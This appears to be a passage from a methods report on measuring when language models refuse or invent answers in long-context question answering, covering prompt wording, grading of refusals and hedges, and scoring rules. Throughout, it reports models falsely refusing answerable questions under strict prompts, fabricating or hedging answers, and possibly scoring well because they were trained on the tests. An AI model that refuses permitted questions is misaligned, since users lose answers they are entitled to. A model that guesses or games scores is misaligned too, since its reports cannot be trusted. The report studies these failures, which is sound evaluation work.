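Once both versions of each text are ready, the evaluator has to write an instruction that allows the model to refuse and a rule for deciding which replies count as refusals. Both can greatly change the scores. Allowing a model to reply "not stated" can make it miss answers it would otherwise have given. In one case below, the same ten replies give a refusal accuracy of 0% or 90%, depending on how the evaluator grades replies in which the model says the answer is missing but then gives one anyway.

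### Offering "none" as a reply

*One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) introduces ONERULER, which adapts the RULER tests to 26 languages. The haystack is a book, such as *Little Women* for English, and the needle gives a magic number for some word, as in RULER. The question is which magic numbers the text mentions for that word. The simplest task always includes the needle and has no distractors.

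Kim and colleagues ran this task with and without one extra sentence in the prompt: "If no such numbers exist, please answer 'none'." They used texts of 8K, 32K, 64K and 128K tokens. The sentence caused many more errors in the long texts, and at 128K it lowered average accuracy by 32%. The needle was in the text either way, so the models could apparently find many of the numbers that they failed to report when "none" was an option.

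They suggest that the sentence may make models too cautious, or that developers may have trained the models on needle tests in which the answer always exists. If the second explanation is right, some of the near-perfect scores on the plain test reflect practice at that test. Either way, accuracy on an ordinary needle test is a poor substitute for answer accuracy in a paired test, where the model is allowed to refuse.

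In the paper's appendix, the control prompt still contains the "none" sentence it is supposed to lack. This is probably a copying error, since two identical prompts would be unlikely to produce such a large gap, but it leaves the control prompt's exact wording uncertain.

On the single-needle task, OpenAI's o3-mini-high made the most errors and was much more likely than the other models to answer "none" when the number was there. This reasoning model from early 2025 writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It wrote far more reasoning when it was wrong than when it was right, so longer reasoning did not prevent false refusals. Across all the needle tasks at 128K, it scored 67% in English and 92% in Polish.

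ONERULER may understate the problem, because Kim and colleagues calculated accuracy after discarding "refusals" and replies in which a reasoning model reached its output limit before answering. They don't define a refusal or say how many they discarded, but the term can't include the reply "none", which they counted as an error when the needle was present. If a model wrote "I cannot find such a number" about a text that contained one, that was a false refusal, and discarding it would raise the model's accuracy. Discarding the unfinished replies probably raised o3-mini-high's accuracy too, since it tended to answer wrongly when it reasoned at length.

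A separate task tests the opposite case. The text gives magic numbers for four words and the question asks about a fifth, so the right reply is "none". Models often gave one of the four numbers instead. Another task also has four such sentences, but one of them answers the question. The two tasks would pair well if they used the same books and positions, but Kim and colleagues report them separately, so their results don't give a joint accuracy. The absent-needle task is also fairly easy in one respect, because no magic-number sentence mentions the fifth word.

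The language of the instructions also affected accuracy. With Korean texts of 128K tokens, average accuracy rose from 61% to 78% when the instructions were in English instead of Korean. With English texts of 64K tokens, it fell from 91% to 71% when the instructions were in Korean instead of English. Some of these differences may arise because models answer "none" more readily in one language than in another, but the paper does not break down the errors in that experiment.

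### Telling the model not to make things up

Many developers not only let the model decline to answer but also forbid it to invent anything. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured the downsides of such a prompt. They inserted made-up facts into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine* and gave four models 30-question quizzes. Some questions asked for a stated fact, some for a conclusion that followed from the facts, and some for information the story did not contain.

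The standard prompt told the model to give the most logical answer it could infer from the text. The stricter prompt added that the model should reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the information was neither explicit nor implicit. It also prohibited assumptions and ended with "Don't make it up." The table shows the results for the longest text each model was given.

| Model | Tokens | Stated facts right, standard prompt | Stated facts right, strict prompt | No invention, standard prompt | No invention, strict prompt |
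|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 89% | 72% | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68% | 67% | 78% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 99% | 97% | 84% | 87% |

The strict prompt had a large effect only on GPT-5 mini. The model invented fewer answers, but on long texts it lost 17 points on stated facts and 20 on conclusions. Its loss on stated facts averaged only 6 points over all text lengths, so a test on shorter texts would have made the prompt seem to have almost no downside. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt had little effect on either kind of error.

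Ebrahimzadeh and Salili warn that GPT-5 mini's better score for avoiding inventions is partly misleading, because it was highest where the model had stopped answering. In one quiz, they spread ten facts around the middle of the text. With the standard prompt, GPT-5 mini got 60% of the stated facts right and avoided inventing an answer 80% of the time. With the strict prompt, the figures were 0% and 100%. Each result comes from a single quiz in which the model answered all 30 questions in one reply, so ten refusals may reflect one repeated decision. Asking each question separately avoids this problem.

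The strict prompt both supplied a refusal and prohibited assumptions, so the study can't show which change caused the loss. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suspect that a gentler instruction would recover some of the lost answers but let through more invented ones, though they did not test one.

An explicit rule can also fail to produce refusals. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models business questions along with documents returned by a search. In 227 cases the documents did not contain enough evidence. Some prompts included rules for handling evidence, such as reporting missing information or citing sources. The rules made a statistically significant difference to refusal accuracy in only two models. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, refused only 42.7% of the time.

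This is weaker evidence than a comparison of two prompts on the same question would be. Miao and colleagues did not assign the rules at random, so the questions that came with them may have been harder. The prompts also contained about eight requirements on average, on matters such as format and tone, and a rule about missing evidence is easier to overlook in such a list than in LongBioBench's short instruction.

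### Adding an unanswerable example

Evaluators often put worked examples in the prompt to show the model the format they want. Sinha and McDonald found in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) that an example ending in a refusal can also change how often the model refuses. They tested 13 models on 614 questions about radiology reports. Physicians had written the questions without seeing the reports, and 154 of the questions had no answer in them. Because the reports are short, the experiment separates the effect of the prompt from the difficulty of searching a long text.

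Sinha and McDonald tested each model with no examples, then with one answerable example, then with two, and finally with an unanswerable example added. The question in the unanswerable example was about gallbladder stones, but the report described a bile duct stone in a patient whose gallbladder had been removed. The example included an explanation that the information was not in the report.

After this addition, 12 of the 13 models refused more of the answerable questions. The average false refusal rate rose from 10.5% to 14.2%, while the average false answer rate fell from 17.1% to 14.3%. The quality of the answers the models did give hardly changed.

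The example seems to have made the models more reluctant to answer in general, without making them much better at choosing when to refuse. Sinha and McDonald looked up what each model had answered before it began to refuse. If the example had taught the models to recognise when they lacked an answer, the new refusals should mostly have replaced bad answers. But of the answers lost to the 272 new refusals on answerable questions, about three quarters had an F1 of at least 0.5. The lost answers had an average F1 of 0.701, compared with 0.745 for the questions that the models still answered. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, though the models may have had a modest tendency to drop weaker answers.

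Sinha and McDonald estimate that the models lost about three good answers for each false answer they stopped giving. That ratio depends on the dataset, which has three answerable questions for every unanswerable one. A paired test has equal numbers of each, so at the average rates above, 100 pairs would produce 3.7 more false refusals and 2.8 fewer false answers, a much more even exchange. One model, Llama 4 Scout, accounted for 34 of the net reduction of 55 false answers.

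The experiment used only one unanswerable example, and it always came third, so some of the effect may come from having a third example. Still, an evaluator who uses examples should keep them the same for both versions of the text and report whether any ends in a refusal. Yang and colleagues included two examples in every prompt when they followed Qwen2.5-7B through long-context training, but they don't say whether either showed a refusal. If the examples stayed the same throughout, they would not explain the decline during training, but they could have raised or lowered the scores at every step.

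### "I don't know" and "not stated"

The reply "I don't know the hobby of P1" is about the model, while "The text does not state the hobby of P1" is a claim about the text and can be false. The difference matters to someone checking a lease for a pet clause, who should keep looking if the model merely failed to find one but can stop if the lease has none.

LongBioBench's instruction prescribes the same reply, "The answer is not explicitly stated", whether the model can't find the answer or the text doesn't state it. Suppose the model fails to find P1's biography among a thousand biographies. If it follows the instruction, it gives this reply on both versions of the context. The reply is false on the intact context, which states P1's hobby, but true on the answer-removed context, where the model gets credit for it. Refusal accuracy therefore can't distinguish a model that read P1's biography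 and noticed that the hobby was missing from one that never found the biography.

Joint accuracy penalizes a model that refuses even when the answer is present, because the model fails the intact half of the test. But an evaluator who wants to know why a model refused needs a better instruction. One option is to offer two replies, such as "I could not find the answer" and "The text does not state the answer". When the answer is in the context, the first reply truthfully admits that the model missed it, while the second makes a false claim about the document. Neither reply invents an answer when it has been removed, but only the second tells the reader that the text does not state it.

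Which of these replies a model gives may have little to do with the result of its search. The intact contexts provide a check. If a model often replies "the text does not state the answer" when the text does state it, the same reply on answer-removed contexts is weak evidence that the model detected the answer's absence.

Other tests also offer a single reply, but the wording differs:

| Test | When the model should refuse | What it should reply |
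|---|---|---|
| LongBioBench | It does not know, or the text does not explicitly state the answer | "The answer is not explicitly stated" |
| ONERULER | No such numbers exist | "none" |
| Ebrahimzadeh and Salili | The text neither states nor implies the answer | "Not mentioned in the text or story" |

The word "explicitly" also matters when a document implies a fact without stating it. This doesn't happen in the IDK task, where a template sentence either gives the hobby or is missing, but it can in ordinary documents. The model should then refuse under LongBioBench's wording but answer under Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's. An evaluator who reuses the LongBioBench instruction on real documents should decide which response is correct and say so in the prompt.

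LongBioBench's prompt also supplies the beginning of the model's reply. It ends with "Based on the provided context," and a slot for an opening that depends on the question. The paper does not print a completed example, but the slot's name, "question_prefix", suggests something like "the hobby of P1 is". The most natural next word would then be a hobby, and a model refusing in the required words would have to write "the hobby of P1 is The answer is not explicitly stated".

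Such an opening probably pushes models towards answering, which might reduce false refusals on intact contexts and increase invented answers where the answer has been removed. Anthropic's opening for Claude 2.1 greatly reduced false refusals, and Hsieh and colleagues used openings partly to prevent refusals. Yang and colleagues did not test the effect of theirs. Running the IDK task with and without the opening, on both versions of the text, would show how much of a model's false answer rate comes from it.

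### Recognising a refusal

The simplest way to grade a refusal is to require the exact sentence from the instruction. This is easy and repeatable, but it misses refusals worded differently, such as "The text gives no hobby for P1". On an answer-removed context, that reply would count as an invention, making refusal accuracy too low. On an intact context, it would count as a wrong answer, making the false refusal rate too low. Yang and colleagues describe exact matching for the retrieval tasks but do not say how they match refusals. The matching method could matter a good deal when the opening of the reply is pre-filled, because a model that continues "the hobby of P1 is" with "not explicitly stated" has refused correctly without producing the full sentence.

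A keyword rule accepts any reply that contains a phrase such as "not stated" or "does not mention". It catches more refusals, but it also accepts hedges, which admit the gap and offer an answer anyway, such as "It is not stated, but P1 probably enjoys mycology". The table shows how the methods would grade four replies after the evaluator has deleted P1's hobby.

| Reply | Exact match | Keyword rule | Three categories |
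|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is not explicitly stated" | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| "The text gives no hobby for P1" | Not a refusal | Depends on the list of phrases | Refusal |
| "It is not stated, but P1 probably enjoys mycology" | Not a refusal | Refusal | Hedge |
| "Mycology" | Not a refusal | Not a refusal | Answer |

Hedges can be very common. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems that answer questions from 245 Korean policy reports. The MARO system uses a chain of language-model steps to plan, search, write and check an answer. The other system searches once and writes one reply, and it is told to say it cannot confirm the answer if the passages do not contain it. Of the 100 questions, 10 had no answer in the reports.

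The simpler system refused all 10 unanswerable questions in each of three runs, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. In about half of those mistaken refusals, its search had returned at least one relevant passage, so Khoeurn and colleagues attribute that half to the strict instruction and the rest to failed searches.

MARO never gave a plain refusal to the unanswerable questions. In the first run it hedged on nine and answered one outright. One of the hedged questions asked for Cheongju's 2024 budget for an on-demand bus service. MARO replied that the material did not directly state the figure, then described the city's general bus subsidies in 2019 and 2020. MARO's refusal accuracy in that run was 90% if hedges count as refusals and 0% if they don't.

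Khoeurn and colleagues therefore sorted replies into refusals, hedges and answers. Their program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained the Korean phrase for "cannot be confirmed" and was shorter than 400 characters. It counted longer replies with that phrase as hedges, along with any reply containing one of seven other phrases, such as "not stated". A short reply that said only that the figure was "not stated" would therefore be wrongly counted as a hedge. The simpler system avoided this problem because its prompt supplied the phrase that the program looked for.

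Khoeurn and colleagues also had a language model judge the answers, with a field for whether the system had correctly declined. Six people read the replies to the unanswerable questions from the first run and gave 80 verdicts on whether the system had refused to answer. The judge's field matched 45 of these verdicts (56%), little better than chance, while the keyword program matched 67 (84%). The test was small, since the 80 verdicts covered only 20 different replies, but because of it they dropped the judge's field from their refusal statistics.

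Part of the problem may be the question the judge had to answer. One human reviewer first read the refusal item as asking whether a refusal would be appropriate, rather than whether the reply had refused, and had to rate those replies again. A model judge could make the same mistake.

Model judges did much better in the other studies. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili used GPT-5 mini as their judge, although it was also one of the models under test, and its grades matched a person's on 59 of 60 replies. Only 20 of those replies concerned missing information, and the strict prompt had supplied a standard refusal that is easy to recognise. Miao and colleagues compared three judges, which gave Gemini 2.5 Pro refusal accuracies of 33.6%, 34.5% and 35.8% and ranked four models in the same order. The three judges could all misclassify hedges in the same way, but the main judge also matched human labels on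 88% of 150 sampled cases, which covered other judgements as well as refusals.

Evaluators can make a judge's task clearer by splitting it into two factual questions: does the reply say that the text lacks the answer, and does it offer an answer? A reply that does only the first is a refusal, one that does only the second is an answer, and one that does both is a hedge. In LongBioBench, a program could replace the judge on the second question by searching the reply for any hobby on the benchmark's list. People should still read a sample that includes many long or mixed replies.

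Having the model fill in a separate yes-or-no field also avoids the need to interpret its wording. Sinha and McDonald asked for an answer and a field stating whether the question was answerable, and used only that field to grade refusals. If a model marked a question as answerable but gave no answer, they counted that as an answer. They counted a call as a refusal if it failed three times, which could have inflated refusal accuracy, but only 3 of nearly 32,000 calls failed this way. Where failures are more common, the evaluator should report them separately and keep them in the total, so that a model can't improve its score by failing to reply.

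Whatever the grading method, the evaluator has to treat hedges the same way in both halves of a pair. Suppose a model always replies "It is not stated, but it may be" and then names a hobby. A lenient program might search for "dandyism" in the reply to the intact context and for "not stated" in the reply to the answer-removed context. The model would then pass every pair in which it named the right hobby, even though it never distinguished a text that contains the answer from one that does not. Counting a hedge as a failure in both halves prevents this, and reporting the number of hedges shows how much that choice affects the score.

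## Combining the two halves into one score

Grading the replies produces two numbers, A for the intact contexts and R for the contexts with the answer removed. To rank models, the evaluator has to combine A and R into one number, and the method chosen can change which model comes first.

Suppose an evaluator tests three models on 100 pairs. Model X answers correctly on 90 of the intact contexts and refuses on 50 of those with the answer removed. Model Y answers correctly on 50 and refuses on 90. Model Z refuses every time. If a tenant used X to check leases for pet clauses, X would find almost all of them, but it would also invent one for half the leases that have none. Y would seldom invent a clause but would miss half the real ones. Z would be useless to the tenant because it would never find a clause.

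### What each rule gives X, Y and Z

LongBioBench combines the two halves using joint accuracy (J). Z scores 0% on J, and so does any model that never refuses, however well it searches. X and Y both score somewhere between 40% and 50%.

The mean of A and R is simpler, since the evaluator doesn't have to match up the replies. X and Y both average 70%. Z averages 50%, as does a model that never refuses but finds every answer in the context. A mean of 55% may therefore be only slightly better than refusing everything.

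Several different scores are called F1. The word-overlap F1 in SQuAD 2.0 is close to the mean of A and R, with partial credit for partly right answers, so a model that refused every question would score 50% on a test made of pairs.

More often, F1 combines precision and recall. If the evaluator is scoring answers, precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall is A. F1 is then twice the number of right answers, divided by the number of answers given plus the number of questions that have an answer. A model that never refuses and finds everything gives 100 right answers out of 200, so its F1 is 200/300, or 66.7%. The evaluator can also score refusals this way, using the share of refusals that are correct as precision and R as recall. Z then gets 66.7%. The harmonic mean of A and R, 2AR/(A + R), avoids both problems because it is zero whenever either A or R is zero.

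Penalty scores give +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. X scores 90 points on the intact contexts and loses 50 on those with the answer removed, for a total of 40. Y scores 50 and loses 10, also for a total of 40. Z gets 0. A model that never refuses gets 0 at best, and −40 if it finds only 80 of the 100 answers.

However, a refusal is the right reply when the answer is missing, so an evaluator might give it +1. Z would then score 100 and X 90. Anyone who applies a penalty score to pairs should say how many points a correct refusal earns.

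The table assumes X and Y refuse whenever they fail on an intact context. The last column is for a model that never refuses and finds every answer that is present.

| Rule | X | Y | Z (always refuses) | Never refuses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Joint accuracy | 40–50% | 40–50% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean of A and R | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Harmonic mean of A and R | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0% | 0% |
| F1 for answers | 75% | 62.5% | 0% | 66.7% |
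| F1 for refusals | 62.5% | 75% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Penalty score, 0 for every refusal | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty score, +1 for a correct refusal | 90 | 130 | 100 | 0 |

The model that never refuses beats Y on F1 for answers, and Z beats X on F1 for refusals. Only joint accuracy, the two means and the first penalty score rank both X and Y above the model that never refuses and the one that always refuses.

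Joint accuracy and the two means count a false refusal and a wrong answer as the same error. If Y named the wrong hobby instead of refusing on the 50 intact contexts where it failed, its A, R and J would stay the same, but its first penalty score would drop from 40 to −10. For a tenant, a wrong answer about a pet clause does more harm than "not stated", which might at least prompt another look.

### How far A and R determine J

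A model passes a pair only if it is right on both versions, so J can't be higher than A or R. The lowest possible J comes from counting failures. X fails on 10 intact contexts and 50 answer-removed ones. If no pair contains two failures, X fails 60 pairs and passes 40. If the 10 intact failures all belong to pairs that X fails anyway, it fails only 50 and passes 50. In general, with 1 standing for 100%:

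max(0, A + R − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(A, R)

Swapping A and R changes nothing in this formula, which is why X and Y have the same limits despite their opposite faults.

When A and R add up to more than 100%, the distance between the limits on J equals the failure rate on the better half, which is 10 points for X. If a model finds 99% of the answers, its J can't be more than one point below R. Matching the replies therefore adds little to R when a model finds almost every answer.

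Matching matters much more when the model is mediocre on both halves. Whether or not the text contains the answer, a model might refuse the same 50 questions and name a hobby for the other 50. If the hobbies it names are right whenever the text contains them, A and R are both 50%, but J is 0% because the model never changes its behaviour when the answer is removed. A model that passes both halves of 50 pairs and fails both halves of the other 50 would also have an A and an R of 50%, but its J would be 50%.

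If success on one half were unrelated to success on the other, J would equal A × R, or 45% for X and Y. In the earlier table of 100 made-up pairs, A was 80% and R was 73%, so A × R was 58.4%. J was 60%, so success on both halves was slightly more common than expected by chance.

Results on the two halves are often related. J would be above the product if some texts were harder to search than others in both versions, and below it if the model tended to refuse certain questions whatever the text contained. So when a benchmark publishes only A and R, the product is a rough guess at J, and the limits are safer to use.

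### Dual accuracy in tests with images

*Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same rule to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and calls it dual accuracy. A model passes a pair only if it answers both the ordinary question and the altered version correctly. One test deletes the right option from 820 multiple-choice questions about images, so the model should reply that none of the options is correct. A second test pairs the question with unrelated options, and a third pairs it with an unrelated image.

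That matches the definition of J, but Miyai and colleagues score answers differently from LongBioBench in two ways. They ask each question several times with the options in rotated order and require the model to be right every time, which makes lucky guesses rarer and scores lower. They also accept a reply that describes the deleted option, because the picture still shows it. In LongBioBench, however, "dandyism" is a false answer once the sentence about P1's hobby is removed.

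When the correct option was deleted, most models almost always picked a wrong one unless they were told in the prompt that they could decline. LLaVA-1.5 got 74.4% of the ordinary questions right, but its dual accuracy was 0.6%. GPT-4V got 80.0% right, and its dual accuracy was 49.0%, or 56.1% when the prompt included instructions for what to reply if every option was wrong.

For LLaVA-NeXT-34B, adding "None of the above" to the options lowered dual accuracy from 53.2% to 29.9%. The model may have started choosing that option even when another option was correct, as models did with "none" in ONERULER, but we would need A and R to know.

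Miyai and colleagues treat accuracy on the ordinary questions as the upper limit of dual accuracy. This follows from the formula if both figures come from the same replies, but they measured the limit with a different prompt, chosen to get high scores on ordinary questions. The measured limit is a useful estimate of what a model could achieve, though a model could in principle exceed it.

The same issue arises when training changes the model. In *CLIP-UP*, Vardi, Nir and Shamir (2025) gave vision-language models an extra signal about how well the image matches each option. This raised the dual accuracy of one model, Ovis2-16B, from 9.65% to 80.59% on the three tests from *Unsolvable Problem Detection*. Vardi and colleagues compare the new score with a ceiling of 88.38%, the original model's accuracy on ordinary questions.

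The trained model's A was 87.48% and its R was 90.20%, which narrows the possible range for its J to between 77.68% and 87.48%. Its J was 6.89 points below its A because, on that share of pairs, the model answered the ordinary question correctly but failed to decline the altered one.

Vardi and colleagues add that even 88.38% may overstate what the original model understood. A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question by eliminating unlikely options, but this fails when all the options may be wrong. Part of the fall in A after training might therefore reflect fewer correct guesses rather than a loss of knowledge.

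They also tested Ovis2-16B on RGQA, a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions about images that aren't multiple choice. The table shows four versions of the model. LoRA is a common method of further training that adjusts a small number of added weights. The means and products are calculated from the published A and R.

| Version of Ovis2-16B | A | R | Mean of A and R | J | A × R |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
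| Original | 69.6% | 12.2% | 40.9% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Prompt allows "I cannot answer" | 29.4% | 94.4% | 61.9% | 26.6% | 27.8% |
| LoRA training | 64.6% | 68.2% | 66.4% | 42.0% | 44.1% |
| CLIP-UP with LoRA | 62.6% | 74.1% | 68.3% | 44.5% | 46.4% |

One sentence in the prompt made the model an extreme case of Y, very good at declining unanswerable questions but 40 points less accurate on the answerable ones. Its mean score is only 4.5 points below that of the LoRA-trained version, but its joint accuracy is 15.4 points lower, because a model that gets 29.4% of the answerable questions right can't pass more than 29.4% of the pairs.

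In the three versions that refused often, J is a little lower than A × R. The LoRA version refused the unanswerable question in 65% of the pairs where it got the answerable one right, and in 74% of the pairs where it got the answerable one wrong. With thousands of questions, the difference is too large to be chance. Something the two questions in a pair share may have made the model more likely to refuse both. Those refusals raise R, but they are weak evidence that the model detected what was missing.

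### A scorer that credits the wrong refusals

Each of these rules requires the evaluator to know which questions have an answer. If the scoring program has to work that out itself, it can give credit for refusing a question that the model should have answered.

Eywa (Joshi, 2026) is a memory system for AI agents. It stores facts from earlier conversations, retrieves those that seem relevant to a question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. The paper discusses LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations spread over many sessions. Of its 1,986 questions, 1,540 are answerable and 446 are adversarial, meaning a system should refuse them.

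Joshi used a scorer modelled on LoCoMo's official one. It could credit a refusal if the exact text of the reference answer did not appear among the retrieved facts. Suppose the reference answer is "7 May" and the retrieved text reads "the day before 8 May". A model that replies "not mentioned" has missed an answer it could have worked out, but the scorer may treat the refusal as correct because "7 May" does not appear in the text.

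This makes some sense if the aim is to judge only the model that writes the answer, since it can't report a fact that the search failed to retrieve. But the system as a whole failed to answer a question that the conversation answers. A system could even score higher with a worse search, because the less it retrieves, the more of its refusals the scorer would accept.

Joshi's remedy is a refusal-aware F1, which gives refusals zero and scores other answers with the ordinary F1 for overlapping words. Under this rule, Z would get zero on the answerable questions. Joshi found the fault in Eywa's own testing software, so it may not affect other LoCoMo results. Joshi does not say how much it had raised any score.

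The formula gives every refusal a zero, although Joshi's explanation makes clear that it is meant only for answerable questions. If it were also applied to the adversarial questions, every correct refusal would count as a failure. In a paired test, it belongs on the intact half, where it works like A with partial credit. It does not measure invented answers, so the evaluator still needs R.

A paired test can avoid the original fault because the evaluator makes both versions of each text and can record which one contains the answer. The scorer then doesn't need to search the text for it.

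### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Many benchmarks have no answer-removed half. They score a right answer as 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", as 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is one reason language models still make things up.

Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and refusing earns nothing. Guessing scores higher on average whenever that chance is above zero, so a model gets the highest expected score by never refusing. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

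OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and refused 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and refused 52%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate but made almost three times as many errors. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51, both below the 0 a model would get by refusing every question.

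Kalai and colleagues propose setting the penalty for errors according to how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and an error −L. An answer with probability p of being right then scores p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% confident if the penalty is 1, 75% if it is 3 and 90% if it is 9. Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the penalty, so that a model can adjust when it answers, as students do when they know how an exam is marked.

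The choice of penalty also determines whether X or Y scores higher. If both refuse whenever they fail on an intact context, X scores 90 − 50L over the 100 pairs and Y scores 50 − 10L. With no penalty, X leads 90 to 50. At a penalty of 1, they tie at 40. At 3, Y scores 20 and X scores −60. At 9, both score below Z, which always gets 0.

A paired test discourages guessing in a different way, by including questions for which refusal is the right reply. On a needle-in-a-haystack test, the answer is always in the text, so a model that is unsure should still guess. Suppose instead that the score is the mean of A and R, and that the model assigns a 50% chance to the answer being missing and a 20% chance to its best guess being right. It should then refuse, because a refusal is more likely to earn the point. On intact contexts, though, a refusal still earns no more than a wrong answer.

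Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding a few special tests will change much. They argue that as long as developers mainly compare models by accuracy, a model that admits uncertainty will look worse on most of the tests that matter. If they are right, a paired test in one long-context benchmark would have little influence on how developers train models, even if it measured refusals well.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, reports an experiment in which four models answered the SimpleQA questions with and without a precaution. With the precaution, the model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and refused to answer if they did not. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its average score from 0.43 to 0.52 when one point was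 deducted for each error. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while its score with the same penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a precaution that reduced errors in all four models. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the precaution improved scores at every penalty tested, including zero, where a modified version chose the better of the two answers instead of refusing. The experiment doesn't show that developers have rejected such precautions for this reason.

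It also shows a weakness of large penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, even though the prompt described the scoring. Refusing all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. This is useful evidence that the models were overconfident, but a ranking by this score would put Z first.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a scoring rule used in training can change a model's behaviour. The study rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its replies receive. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the balance between answering more questions and making fewer errors.

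An obvious objection is that refusals don't help anyone, and WildBench's scoring seems to reflect this view. WildBench is the only one of the ten benchmarks that does not grade replies simply as right or wrong. It rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10, giving 3 or 4 to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues point out that "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer that is partly made up.

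OpenAI's response is, in effect, that errors are worse than refusals. The blog post cites the company's guidance that it is better for its models to express uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. This does not make refusals helpful, and it does not settle how many correct answers a model should give up to avoid one error.

Kalai and colleagues go further in the 2026 paper by accepting that the harm an error does depends on the situation. Making up the meaning of an acronym, for example, does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift. They therefore don't recommend one penalty for all errors. When a guess is useful, the prompt can set the penalty to zero and ask for the model's best attempt.

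They concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. Someone who asks about a pet clause will not specify a penalty for errors. The evaluator has to choose the penalty by deciding how many correct answers make up for one invented clause.

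## Why a model may refuse more as the task gets harder

Yang and colleagues don't explain why weaker models tended to refuse every question when the task got harder. A model might refuse because it can no longer find the answers. Or it might find an answer and still reply "not stated" because its instructions or training have made it cautious. Better search would fix only the first problem.

### A simple search model

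Failed searches alone can produce many false refusals. To see how, suppose a language model handles every question in the same three steps, which are simplified for illustration and do not come from a study.

1. The language model searches the text. If the answer is there, it finds it with probability h and reports it.
2. If it has not found the answer, it mistakes a distractor for the answer with probability f. It might, for example, name another person's hobby.
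3. If it has found nothing at all, it says "not stated" with probability q. Otherwise it guesses, and for simplicity every guess is wrong.

On an intact context, the language model refuses only if it misses the answer, ignores the distractors and then chooses to refuse. On an answer-removed context it can't find the answer, so only the last two steps matter. This gives:

A = h

F = (1 − h)(1 − f)q

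R = (1 − f)q

Suppose that f is 0.05 and q is 0.9, so R is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%. With a short text, the language model might find 95% of the answers, so h is 0.95 and F is about 4%. If a longer text lowers h to 0.40, F rises to about 51%. The model now refuses about half the questions whose answers are in the text, although q, the probability that it refuses after an empty search, has not changed.

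R stays at 85.5% throughout because its formula does not include h. Even a language model that never found anything would have an R of 85.5%. A high R therefore does not necessarily mean that a model noticed the answer was missing. In this example, the model says "not stated" whenever it finds nothing, whether the answer is missing or the model overlooked it.

The table starts from the short text and changes one probability at a time.

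| Case | A | F | R | R − F |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short text (h = 0.95, f = 0.05, q = 0.9) | 95% | 4.3% | 85.5% | 81.2% |
| Worse search (h = 0.40) | 40% | 51.3% | 85.5% | 34.2% |
| More misled by distractors (f = 0.40) | 95% | 2.7% | 54.0% | 51.3% |
| Less willing to refuse (q = 0.5) | 95% | 2.4% | 47.5% | 45.1% |

If F rises while R stays level, failed search is a good explanation. But failed search can't explain a rise in R. If R rises, the language model must have become more willing to refuse or less easily misled.

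The evaluator can't tell from A, F and R whether f or q has changed, because the two appear only in the product (1 − f)q. To find out, the evaluator would have to read the false answers and check whether those answers came from distractors in the text.

The last column shows how much more often the language model refuses once the answer is gone:

R − F = (1 − f)q − (1 − h)(1 − f)q = h(1 − f)q

This equals A × R, so it equals J if success on one half of a pair is independent of success on the other. A model that always refuses has R and F both at 100%, so its R − F is zero.

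With real results, R − F can differ from J. Pairs where the model gives a wrong answer on the intact context and refuses when the answer is gone raise R − F relative to J, while pairs where it refuses on the intact context and then invents an answer lower it. The earlier table of 100 made-up pairs had 4 of the first kind and 1 of the second, so R − F was 63% while J was 60%.

### Where the search model fails

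The search model assumes that a language model reacts to an overlooked answer the same way it reacts to a deleted one. Results for Sonnet 5 in *Prompt Design at Scale* cast some doubt on this. With a markdown text of about 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 gave 60 replies to questions whose answers were in the text, and 40 were right. It never invented an answer when the fact was absent, so its R was 100%, and the search model would predict that the other 20 replies were all refusals. About 15 were refusals and 5 were wrong answers. However, the numbers are small, and the two kinds of question were about different facts.

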